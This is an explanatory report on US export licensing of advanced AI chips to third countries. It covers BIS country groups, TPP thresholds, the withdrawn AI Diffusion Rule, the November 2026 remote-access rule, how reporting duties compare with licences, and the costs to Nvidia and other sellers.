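# Export Licensing for Advanced AI Chips: Does It Keep Them from Restricted Users, and What Does It Cost Third Countries?

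## What is an export licence for an AI chip, and which countries need one?

An export licence is a government's permission, given case by case, to send a controlled item to a named buyer abroad. Most American goods can be exported without one, but since October 2022 sellers have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The US government has since extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, dropped parts of it and added new ones, most recently on 19 November 2026.

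Many of the countries on the list are on good terms with the United States. Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Singapore may all buy the chips once the seller has a licence. The United States requires one mainly because it fears that the chips, or the computing power they supply, will end up with Chinese companies. A third country here is any country other than the United States that is not barred from buying. Its firms may buy the chips, host them in data centres, resell them or rent them out.

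The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules make up the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy work with it on export controls. BIS often issues chip rules as "interim final" rules, which take effect before it collects public comments, so the wording of the November 2026 rule could still change after comments close in January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

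Export controls on AI target chips because they are easier to control than models. Developers train an AI model by running vast numbers of simple calculations on thousands of specialised processors joined into a cluster, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual benchmark for these processors. Model designs are often public and a finished model is a file that a thief can copy, whereas a cluster is large and expensive, and somebody has to ship it. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is based on the reasoning that whoever controls large shipments of the chips has considerable control over who can train the most advanced models. BIS first justified the controls by arguing that China's armed forces and intelligence services might use the chips, for example, to speed up military decisions, improve calculations for weapons design and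 run mass surveillance. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, adds cyber-espionage and disinformation to these concerns.

BIS also has a competing aim, to spread American AI technology abroad. In its 2025 framework, it said the world cannot get the full economic benefit of AI unless vetted foreign buyers can get the chips in large quantities, and in its November 2026 announcement it referred to promoting American technology worldwide. Much of the back-and-forth in policy since 2022 comes from officials weighing these two aims differently.

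### How US rules reach a chip outside the United States

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover re-exports and in-country transfers as well as exports, because a control on exports alone would be easy to evade. An export sends an item out of the United States. A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, as when a server maker in Taiwan sells to a cloud company in Malaysia. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within a foreign country, as when that cloud company sells the servers to another company in Kuala Lumpur. Any of the three can require a licence, which whoever sends or transfers the item must get, whether or not they are American.

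Most advanced Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if it is the product of certain US technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly every chip relevant here. A covered chip stays covered inside a foreign-made circuit board or server, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

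### Total processing performance

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, BIS adds up their scores, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score.

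Nvidia rates the fastest version of its H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Half of those are multiplications, so MacTOPS is about 494.5 and TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the chip performs twice as many operations, but each counts half as much, so the score is the same. People usually round it to 16,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch used this rounded figure to equate 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s. Dividing any TPP limit by 16,000 converts it to H100-equivalents, which are easier to picture.

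A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the top controlled class, which the regulations label 3A090.a. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls in the top class if its performance density (TPP divided by the silicon's area in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from assembling a forbidden amount of computing power out of many smaller chips. A lower class, 3A090.b, covers some weaker chips, and a parallel entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain controlled chips.

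TPP measures only arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has the same score as the H100, but its memory is considerably faster, which makes it better for many AI tasks. BIS has since begun to set a separate limit on memory speed where it wants to distinguish chips more finely.

### Country groups, review policies and ways to avoid a licence

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country can be in several at once. A:5 holds close partners and A:6 a further set of trusted ones. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. The D:5 list includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. A seller generally needs a licence to send the top class of chips to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6.

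BIS considers where a buyer is headquartered as well as the country group of the destination. A restricted user is a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or one whose ultimate parent is. A seller needs a licence to supply a restricted user anywhere in the world. For example, a seller needs a licence to ship chips to a Chinese company's office in Frankfurt, even if it could ship the same chips to a German firm there without one.

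The chance of getting a licence depends on the review policy officials apply. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless something looks wrong. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can show an unusual reason to grant it. Case-by-case review falls between the two and is the least predictable for a buyer planning a data centre. Qatar and Russia are both on the licensed list, but applications for Qatar start with a presumption of approval and those for Russia with a presumption of denial.

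Some shipments do not need individual review. A licence exception allows a shipment to go without a licence if it meets stated conditions. One current exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, manufacture or store them, but not to train AI models on them. A validated end user is a buyer whom BIS has vetted once and who can then receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment. BIS created a special version of this status for data centres in October 2024 and abolished it in November 2026, but the general programme remains.

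### From October 2022 to November 2026

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, or to certain companies on the Entity List, the bureau's list of foreign organisations subject to extra licence requirements. The bureau identified the chips partly by speed and partly by interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the H800, essentially an H100 with slower links, in China.

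In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the bandwidth test and added one based on performance density. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which follows an earlier rule of the same title, took effect that November. It extended the licence requirement to restricted users worldwide and to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 outside the trusted groups, about 40 in total. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists these countries, which include Afghanistan, Egypt, the Gulf monarchies, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Vietnam and Zimbabwe. Applications for countries without an embargo carried a presumption of approval, so for most of the countries the change mainly meant paperwork and delay rather than refusal.

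The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country, then eased it according to which of three tiers a country was in.

Buyers from eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could have kept receiving chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS left the near-ban on exports to Macau and the embargoed countries unchanged. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel, each got a cap of 790 million TPP for the three years 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A government that gave security assurances could have had its cap raised, at most to double. A separate exception covered small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer (about 1,700 H100-equivalents).

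A company in the middle tier could avoid the national cap by becoming a validated end user. Its own allowance in each country would then have risen from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100-equivalents) to just over 5 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS chose those figures to keep such clusters roughly a year behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. Big cloud companies from the United States and the eighteen allies could apply for a broader status that let them build almost anywhere, provided they put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs at home. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output.

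None of this came into operation. Industry and several allied governments objected, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts, and on 13 May 2025, two days before sellers had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Sellers had to work out which parts still applied, and some asked whether Chinese-owned companies outside the listed countries still needed licences. BIS confirmed that they did only on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), although the requirement had been in force since November 2023.

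Meanwhile the government had loosened the control on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, moved some exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, sales to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of units shipped to customers in the United States, and the exports may not delay American orders. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere, so a Chinese firm had a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for its data centre in Jakarta.

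In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from the D country groups to A:5, as set out in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register. Under the general formula, this would have ended the licence requirement, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted government agencies and a list of approved companies.

The November 2026 rule finally deleted the AI Diffusion Rule, with its tiers, caps and control on model weights. BIS restored the narrower set of countries covered in 2023 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it regards as unusually likely transit points for diversion, the sending of chips to an undeclared user or country without the required permission. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also extended licensing to remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre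 without possessing them, once a data centre supplies restricted users with more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed as a small order, so the new rule is stricter on this point.

In the new text, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", following Executive Order 14434. An "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip, and the change of name does not affect which chips need a licence.

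### Who needs a licence in December 2026

The requirements below apply to the top class of chips and the servers that contain them. The review policies come from A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the National Law Review and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). A buyer can fall under more than one row. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan counts as a restricted user, whatever the row for Japan allows. The sources differ on which weaker chips get case-by-case review. A&O Shearman includes those for companies headquartered in China or Macau, while the January rule covered only chips physically going to China or Macau.

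| Destination or buyer | Does the seller need a licence? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies and other unlisted countries, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom | No | Not applicable |
| The older licensed group without an arms embargo, such as Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Vietnam | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for government agencies and approved companies | Presumption of approval |
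| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, if the seller files monthly reports | Case by case |
| China, Macau and the other embargoed countries | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for chips up to the H200's class going to China or Macau |
| Restricted users anywhere in the world | Yes | Presumption of denial, subject to the disagreement about weaker chips |
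| Data centres anywhere that supply restricted users with more than 12 million TPP | Yes, unless the computing power serves only commercial recommendation systems and the seller reports it | Case by case |

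## What must be reported under a licence, and what stops being reported without one?

A seller who needs a licence must describe the sale to the US government before the goods move. If no licence is needed, the government may receive a report some weeks later, a short customs entry, or nothing.

The paperwork for the same order of servers can change with the buyer, the country and the date. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 100 servers, each holding eight Nvidia H100s, to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. At about 16,000 TPP per chip, the order comes to about 12.8 million TPP, slightly more than the 12 million a data centre may supply to restricted users before that use needs a licence.

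### An individual licence

If a Malaysian company owns the Johor data centre, the server maker has needed a licence since 19 November 2026. The standard application lists the purchaser, any intermediaries, the final recipient and the end user. It also lists the type of item, quantity, price and intended use. BIS can ask for further documents, including a signed statement from the buyer about how it will use the servers.

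BIS estimates in the Federal Register that each submission takes about 30 minutes. The main work is establishing that the answers are true. For the five countries added in November 2026, BIS considers the buyer and also how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The Malaysian company could therefore lose its order because of Malaysia's record.

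BIS can also ask who will use the chips remotely. Its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China and Macau requires applicants to show that the buyer will screen its customers rigorously enough to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Applicants must also list any remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. These requirements cover only one narrow category of sale, but they show how much BIS can learn before the chips ship.

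Officials can refuse the application, approve it or approve it with conditions. A condition might cap the quantity, forbid resale, or require the seller to report each delivery or the buyer to admit American inspectors. The licence holder has to give the conditions in writing to the companies they bind. If the Johor company accepts a ban on resale and then sells 20 of the servers to a neighbour, it has broken the terms of the licence, and BIS does not have to prove that the neighbour is Chinese.

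Unless the licence requires deliveries to be reported, though, an approved application shows only what the seller planned to ship. Licences generally last four years, and sellers do not always use them in full. BIS may not know about the shortfall if it approves 100 servers for Johor and only 60 arrive.

### Vetting the data centre once

In October 2024 BIS tried to replace repeated licence applications with one thorough examination of the buyer. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened the validated end-user programme to data centres. Applicants had to describe their customers and security arrangements, and agree to periodic reporting and on-site reviews by US officials if approved.

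For the Johor order, the government would have learned much more about the data centre than an ordinary application contains, particularly who rented its computing power. But it would have learned less about each delivery, and learned it later, because it would have depended on the operator's own reports.

BIS may never have approved a data centre as a validated end user. It publishes the names of validated end users in its regulations, so any approval would have been public. Yet neither Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) nor Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names a company that lost the status when the programme was abolished. BIS also changed the programme's terms within a few months of opening it, when the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added what Export Compliance Daily called stringent new security conditions. JD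 Supra (2025) reported that some of the baseline security duties were to start only on 15 January 2026. By then BIS had not enforced the rule for eight months.

The general validated end-user programme remains, but its reporting duty would add little here. Under *Special Reporting and Notification*, a part of BIS's regulations, exporters must report twice a year on goods sent to validated end users. They report only goods on the Sensitive List of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about 40 countries. Each entry gives the item's classification, the number of units and the country of destination, but not the buyer's name. The United States controls AI chips on its own initiative, outside the Wassenaar lists, so these reports do not appear to cover them.

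### Certifications under the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have replaced many applications with licence exceptions. Buyers from the eighteen favoured allies would have certified their own compliance. The Johor data centre is outside that group, but its 12.8 million TPP would have fitted within the small-order allowance of 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year.

Above the allowance, BIS would have reviewed applications under a presumption of approval until exports to the country reached its allocation, and under a policy of denial after that, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. Because a seller knows its own shipments to Malaysia but not its competitors', BIS would have had to keep a running total of sales across the industry and warn sellers when the country was close to its limit.

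The reporting requirements would have given the government better information about where chips were accumulating than it had before or has had since. But BIS never enforced them, so it never collected the information.

### The approved-buyer list in the United Arab Emirates

If the same servers go to Abu Dhabi, the July 2026 rule lets the seller skip the licence for government agencies and approved companies.

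A company that wants to join the list sends BIS a request for an advisory opinion, the ordinary procedure for asking how the regulations apply to a planned transaction. The same rule created a wider status that covers other sensitive goods, such as military items. For that status, BIS assesses the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record, along with American security and foreign policy interests. BIS does not set out what it will assess for the chips.

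Once a company is on the list, sellers can ship to it without telling BIS in advance. In the July rule's estimate of paperwork changes, BIS lists licence applications, licence exceptions, five-year records and customs filings, but no periodic report on chips. It expects about 50 fewer applications a year across all types of goods, saving 25 hours of work and $950.

Without a licence requirement, companies save very little paperwork, but they no longer have to wait for a decision. BIS loses about 50 chances a year to examine a named sale before it happens.

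The exemption covers a shipment only if the company receiving the goods and every end user are on the list. The seller must make sure of this itself, because nobody files a list of end users with BIS for each shipment. An approved company that bought servers for an unapproved one would be breaking the rule, but the routine filings might not show it.

### Monthly reports on American-owned buyers

If the Johor data centre belongs to an American cloud company, the seller does not need a licence, provided that it sends BIS monthly reports. Morrison Foerster explains that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the items must file these reports. The Taiwanese server maker therefore has to report to the US government on a sale between Taiwan and Malaysia.

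The reporting requirement is in a new section of the regulations, § 743.10. The National Law Review lists what each report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the item's detailed export classification
- the product name and the seller's stock code
- the TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

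The report contains nearly the same information as a licence application, apart from the price and the intended use, but it isn't due until the servers are already on their way or installed. The deadline is the first business day of the month after shipment. If the server maker ships on 30 November 2026, it must report by 1 December, but if it ships a day later, it has until 4 January 2027.

Sellers must file reports to qualify for the exclusion, so a seller that misses one has, on a plain reading, exported without a licence it needed. This gives sellers a strong reason to file, but BIS has no chance to object before the export.

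The National Law Review's list does not include serial numbers, which BIS requires for less powerful goods. According to BIS, exporters who send more than 100 thermal imaging cameras of a certain type to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without a licence must report the serial number of every camera that has one. An older rule on high-performance computers also requires serial numbers, along with the carrier and the air waybill or bill of lading number. An inspector in Johor who has only the monthly report can count 100 servers but cannot tell whether they are the ones the Taiwanese company shipped or replacements brought in for the visit.

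The reports also cover nothing after the sale, so they would not show who rents the computing power or whether the servers are still in Johor a year later.

The exclusion is also looser than the Emirati one. BIS describes it as covering chips destined for companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent. A&O Shearman, Katten and the National Law Review all take this to mean that either the ultimate consignee (the company that finally receives the goods) or the end user must be American, whereas in the UAE the consignee and all end users must be on the list. If they are right, an American company could receive the servers in Johor and host them for a Malaysian end user without a licence. The seller would have to name the Malaysian company as an additional end user in the monthly report, but BIS would see the name only after delivery.

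Other controls still apply to these buyers, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out. WilmerHale notes that the remote-access control has no exemption for data centres that American companies run, so an American cloud company that receives servers under the exclusion still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese firm.

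The November rule also exempts data centres that supply computing power above the threshold to restricted users who use it only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products on a shopping site. To qualify, the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks the supplier made, according to Katten. BIS would not necessarily learn the restricted user's name from the monthly reports.

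### No licence at all

If a German company buys the 100 servers for a data centre in Frankfurt and does not supply restricted users above the threshold, the seller needs no licence and files no monthly report.

The supplier must still warn the buyer, as it must in licence-free sales to approved Emirati buyers and American-owned ones. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the warning must say that anyone who later uses the servers to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted users will need a licence. Katten adds that the notice must be in writing and must mention BIS's guidance on know-your-customer checks. BIS does not automatically get a copy.

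The seller must also obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to produce it. The seller therefore has a file on the Frankfurt data centre, which BIS can ask to see if it has a reason to, though in an ordinary year it may never ask.

Until 19 November 2026, sales to Malaysian companies in Johor worked in much the same way, but without even the warning. In those years Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared in lists of the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Import totals show that chips arrived in a country, but not which company bought them or who used them.

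### Duties that apply on every route

Exporters must file a record with US customs through the Automated Export System for chips that leave the United States. BIS estimates that each filing takes three minutes. It gave UAE buyers favoured status in July 2026 but kept the same filing requirement as for licensed shipments.

However, the system covers exports from the United States, so it has no record of the Johor servers, which go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. This is a large gap because Taiwanese factories make most advanced Nvidia chips. For a direct sale from Taiwan, the licence application or the monthly report may be the only document that reaches BIS. If the seller doesn't have to file either, BIS has to rely on other sources, such as the importing country's customs service, a tip-off or the seller's own files.

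Sellers must keep those files for five years, with or without a licence. This duty alone does not require them to send anything to the government. The files let investigators reconstruct a sale after they become suspicious, though the duty works best with companies that expect to still be in business five years later.

The bans on unlicensed sales to restricted users and for forbidden uses also remain in force. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), describing BIS's May 2026 guidance, stresses this for Chinese-owned buyers. Being on the Emirati list does not override these bans either.

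A seller breaks these rules if it proceeds with a sale knowing that the buyer or use is forbidden. The regulations define knowledge broadly, and Jones Day notes that it includes awareness of a high probability that this is so. A seller must therefore follow up warning signs, known as red flags. The November 2026 rule made one of these much stronger. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the question before proceeding.

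Chip manufacturers also send BIS quarterly reports on the advanced chips they make for certain designers, including product names and quantities. Manufacturers can leave out designers that BIS has already approved by name, and the reports don't show where the chips go afterwards.

### The duties side by side

The table shows how the duties differ by route. The last row applies to all of them.

| Route | Before delivery | After delivery | Can BIS stop the shipment? | Conditions on the buyer or seller |
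|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Application with the parties, items, quantity, price and end use | Whatever the licence requires, such as delivery reports or inspections | Yes, sale by sale | Written for the particular sale |
| Data centre validated end user (October 2024 to November 2026) | One application covering the operator, its customers and its security | Periodic reports and on-site reviews | By refusing or withdrawing the status | Standing conditions on the operator |
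| AI Diffusion Rule exceptions (never enforced) | Certification by buyers from favoured allies | Nothing collected, since BIS did not enforce the rule | Yes, for orders that still needed a licence | Same for every user of an exception |
| Approved buyers in the UAE | One request to join the list; written warning from seller to buyer, not sent to BIS | No periodic report on chips | By refusing or withdrawing approval | All end users must be approved; buyer must get a licence if the use changes |
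| US-owned buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Written warning from seller to buyer, not sent to BIS | Monthly report from the seller | Only if BIS separately tells the seller that it needs a licence | Seller must file the reports; buyer must get a licence if the use changes |
| No licence | Written warning from seller to buyer, not sent to BIS | Nothing, unless BIS asks for the seller's records | Only if BIS separately tells the seller that it needs a licence | Buyer must get a licence if the use changes |
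| Every route | Red-flag inquiries; customs filing if the goods leave the United States | Records kept for five years | Licence needed for known restricted users and end uses | Bans on restricted users and end uses |

### Which parts of a licence can a report replace?

A licence requirement gives officials advance notice of a sale, lets them refuse it and lets them attach enforceable conditions. Reporting can replace the notice if the report comes early enough. In October 2023, BIS created an exception for some weaker chips called Notified Advanced Computing. Under it, a seller told BIS about a planned sale 25 days ahead, and BIS could reply that the sale needed a licence. The monthly reports come after the sale, so they can't replace advance notice.

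The delay matters most when the buyer is a front company. When officials get an application, they can look up the Johor address, find a rented office with no power supply and refuse the licence. If they first read about the sale five weeks later, the office may be empty and the servers gone.

BIS has a reasonable defence for accepting late reports from these buyers, because an American parent company has assets, staff and directors within reach of American courts and will still be there when investigators contact it. The defence is weaker if "consignee or end user" does let American companies receive chips for foreign end users, whom they may not know well.

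Reporting requirements don't let BIS refuse a shipment. The closest substitute is its power under the November 2026 rule to inform a company by letter that it needs a licence to send particular items to particular people or places, as WilmerHale describes. A worrying report about December's shipments could therefore lead BIS to block January's. This is useful against a buyer who places regular orders, but it doesn't stop the first order, which in the Johor example is already 800 H100s.

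BIS can impose some conditions without issuing licences by writing them into the regulations, as with the monthly reporting duty and the written warning to buyers. These conditions have to be the same, or nearly the same, for everyone. BIS cannot use them to make a particular data centre admit inspectors, or to make a particular buyer stop dealing with a doubtful reseller among its customers. To get those commitments, it needs some form of individual approval, such as a licence or an entry on a list like the Emirati one.

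Monthly reports record what sellers shipped, while licence applications record what they planned to ship. BIS's older rule for high-performance computers uses both licences and reports. Exporters must file a post-shipment report by the end of the following month, giving the serial numbers and the licence number, so officials can check the delivery against the licence. The November 2026 rule requires monthly reports only for shipments made without a licence, so officials have no licence to check them against.

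## How much does licensing cost American chip companies?

The paperwork is a small part of what a licence costs a seller. Sellers object mainly to delays and refusals, which may lose them the sale and sometimes the customer.

In January 2025 Nvidia said that the AI Diffusion Rule would weaken American competitiveness, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, warned that it would hand important markets to competitors. When BIS abandoned enforcement of the rule that May, it repeated much of this criticism, saying the rule would have stifled innovation and soured relations with dozens of countries. These objections rest on separate claims about lost sales, smaller research budgets, buyers switching to the Chinese supplier Huawei, developers moving away from American software, and a reputation for unreliable supply.

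Most of the figures people quote for the cost of licensing measure the cost of the controls on China. Licensing exports to third countries is a different policy, and there is much less evidence on what it costs.

### What the controls on China have cost

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for surplus stock and purchase commitments, and that it could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s. Its total revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion.

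These figures are reliable, but they would be a poor guide to the cost of a licence requirement for Malaysia. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the export limits for China, so it had few other buyers for the surplus. A data centre in Johor orders the same chips as an American cloud company, so if its licence is not granted, the seller can offer them to another customer.

The sales Nvidia has missed in China since then are harder to blame on Washington. The United States granted licences for small quantities of the H200, but Nvidia (2026) reported that the Chinese government restricted the purchases. The company took another charge, of $0.4 billion. It also had to absorb a 25% tariff, which the chips incur when they enter the United States for an inspection that the licences require. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that sales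 of licensed chips to China then reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of data-centre revenue, before Nvidia stopped shipping them. Nvidia did not explain why it stopped.

In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues compared US companies whose Chinese customers had come under export restrictions with suppliers that had no such customers. The affected suppliers together lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their bank borrowing, profits and employment fell. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the government had not restricted, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

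Third-country licensing could cost companies more than the refused sales alone if they also drop lawful customers elsewhere to avoid legal trouble. But the losses in the study fell on companies that could not easily find replacement buyers, and in 2026 Nvidia has more buyers than it can supply.

### How much of Nvidia's revenue needs a licence?

Nvidia reports revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters and does not publish sales by destination. Its full report for the quarter to October was still late on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026), so the newest regional figures run to 26 July 2026. The table combines them with the annual figures in Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars, with the share of total revenue in brackets.

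| Customer's headquarters | Year to January 2024 | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.5 (52%) | 77.5 (59%) | 149.6 (69%) | 60.1 (62%) |
| Taiwan | 14.9 (24%) | 23.6 (18%) | 42.3 (20%) | 27.0 (28%) |
| China, including Hong Kong | 12.3 (20%) | 25.0 (19%) | 19.7 (9%) | 7.9 (8%) |
| All other countries | 2.1 (4%) | 4.4 (3%) | 4.3 (2%) | 1.3 (1%) |

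The small figure in the last row may well understate Nvidia's sales to third countries, because a data centre in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia can buy its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, and Nvidia then counts the revenue under Taiwan. For the year to January 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. If that share held for all its Taiwanese revenue, the remaining 24% would be about $10 billion. Adding the "other" row brings the total to about $14.5 billion, or 7% of the year's revenue.

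That estimate is crude because it includes sales to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan itself, which need no licence, and leaves out chips that American cloud companies install abroad. That omission matters less than it may seem, because sales to those companies are exempt from licensing in the five countries added in November 2026. Most chip exports go to American firms building data centres overseas, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

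Customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong spent $7.9 billion with Nvidia in the quarter to July 2026, but licensed data-centre chips shipped to China came to less than $0.9 billion. Nvidia does not break down the other $7 billion, which may include gaming chips and goods that Chinese companies bought for use or resale in other countries. Any of it that came from AI chips for Chinese-owned data centres abroad is at risk under the November rule and BIS's May 2026 guidance.

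That may be part of why Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, estimated that export controls put up to 10% of Nvidia's revenue at risk, as reported in *Nvidia vor den Zahlen* on the German investor site aktiencheck.de. The site does not give his method. Because the figure covers all export controls, it is an upper limit on the cost of third-country licensing, and perhaps well above the actual cost.

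Nvidia's forecasts show no such loss. Colette Kress, its finance chief, told investors in the week of the November rule that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Two weeks later, with the rule in force, she repeated a forecast of about 75% revenue growth for the financial year ending in January 2028. Companies like to reassure investors, just as they like to alarm regulators, but the forecast is better evidence than the lobbying because companies can be sued for misleading investors about a material loss.

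### What a six-month delay costs

Kress's reasoning depends on the shortage. According to CNAS, by the spring of 2026 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, had said that demand was about three times what it could produce, and renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, even though newer chips had come out since. CNAS concluded that every chip sent to China was one fewer for American and allied companies. When sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved factory capacity from the H200 to its newest chips, which American firms had already ordered.

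CNAS made this argument about China, but the same arithmetic applies to any buyer who loses a place in the queue. Suppose a data centre in Johor orders $100 million of servers and BIS takes six months to approve the licence. Assume that the seller has a gross margin of 75%, about the same as Nvidia's, and a cost of capital of 10% a year, and that it has not yet built the servers.

| Situation | What happens to the order | Cost to the seller |
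|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce | The next buyer in the queue takes the slot at the same price, and Johor gets a later one | Close to zero |
| Chips are plentiful and the buyer waits | $75 million of profit arrives six months late and is worth 75 ÷ 1.05 = $71.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Chips are plentiful and the buyer goes elsewhere | The seller loses the whole profit | $75 million |
| Chips are plentiful, with a one-in-five chance that the buyer goes elsewhere | 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 75 | About $18 million |

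Delay itself costs little. Nearly all the cost in the last row comes from the chance that the buyer leaves, and a refusal has the same effect as losing the buyer. The numbers would be different for a server maker, which earns a much thinner margin, or for a small chip company with no queue, whose situation already matches the lower rows of the table.

During a chip shortage, a seller that loses a customer in Johor to export licensing loses no revenue, because another buyer takes the chips. Once the shortage ends, the seller could have served both buyers but has only one. So a shortage can hide the cost of losing a customer for a year or two, but it doesn't remove that cost.

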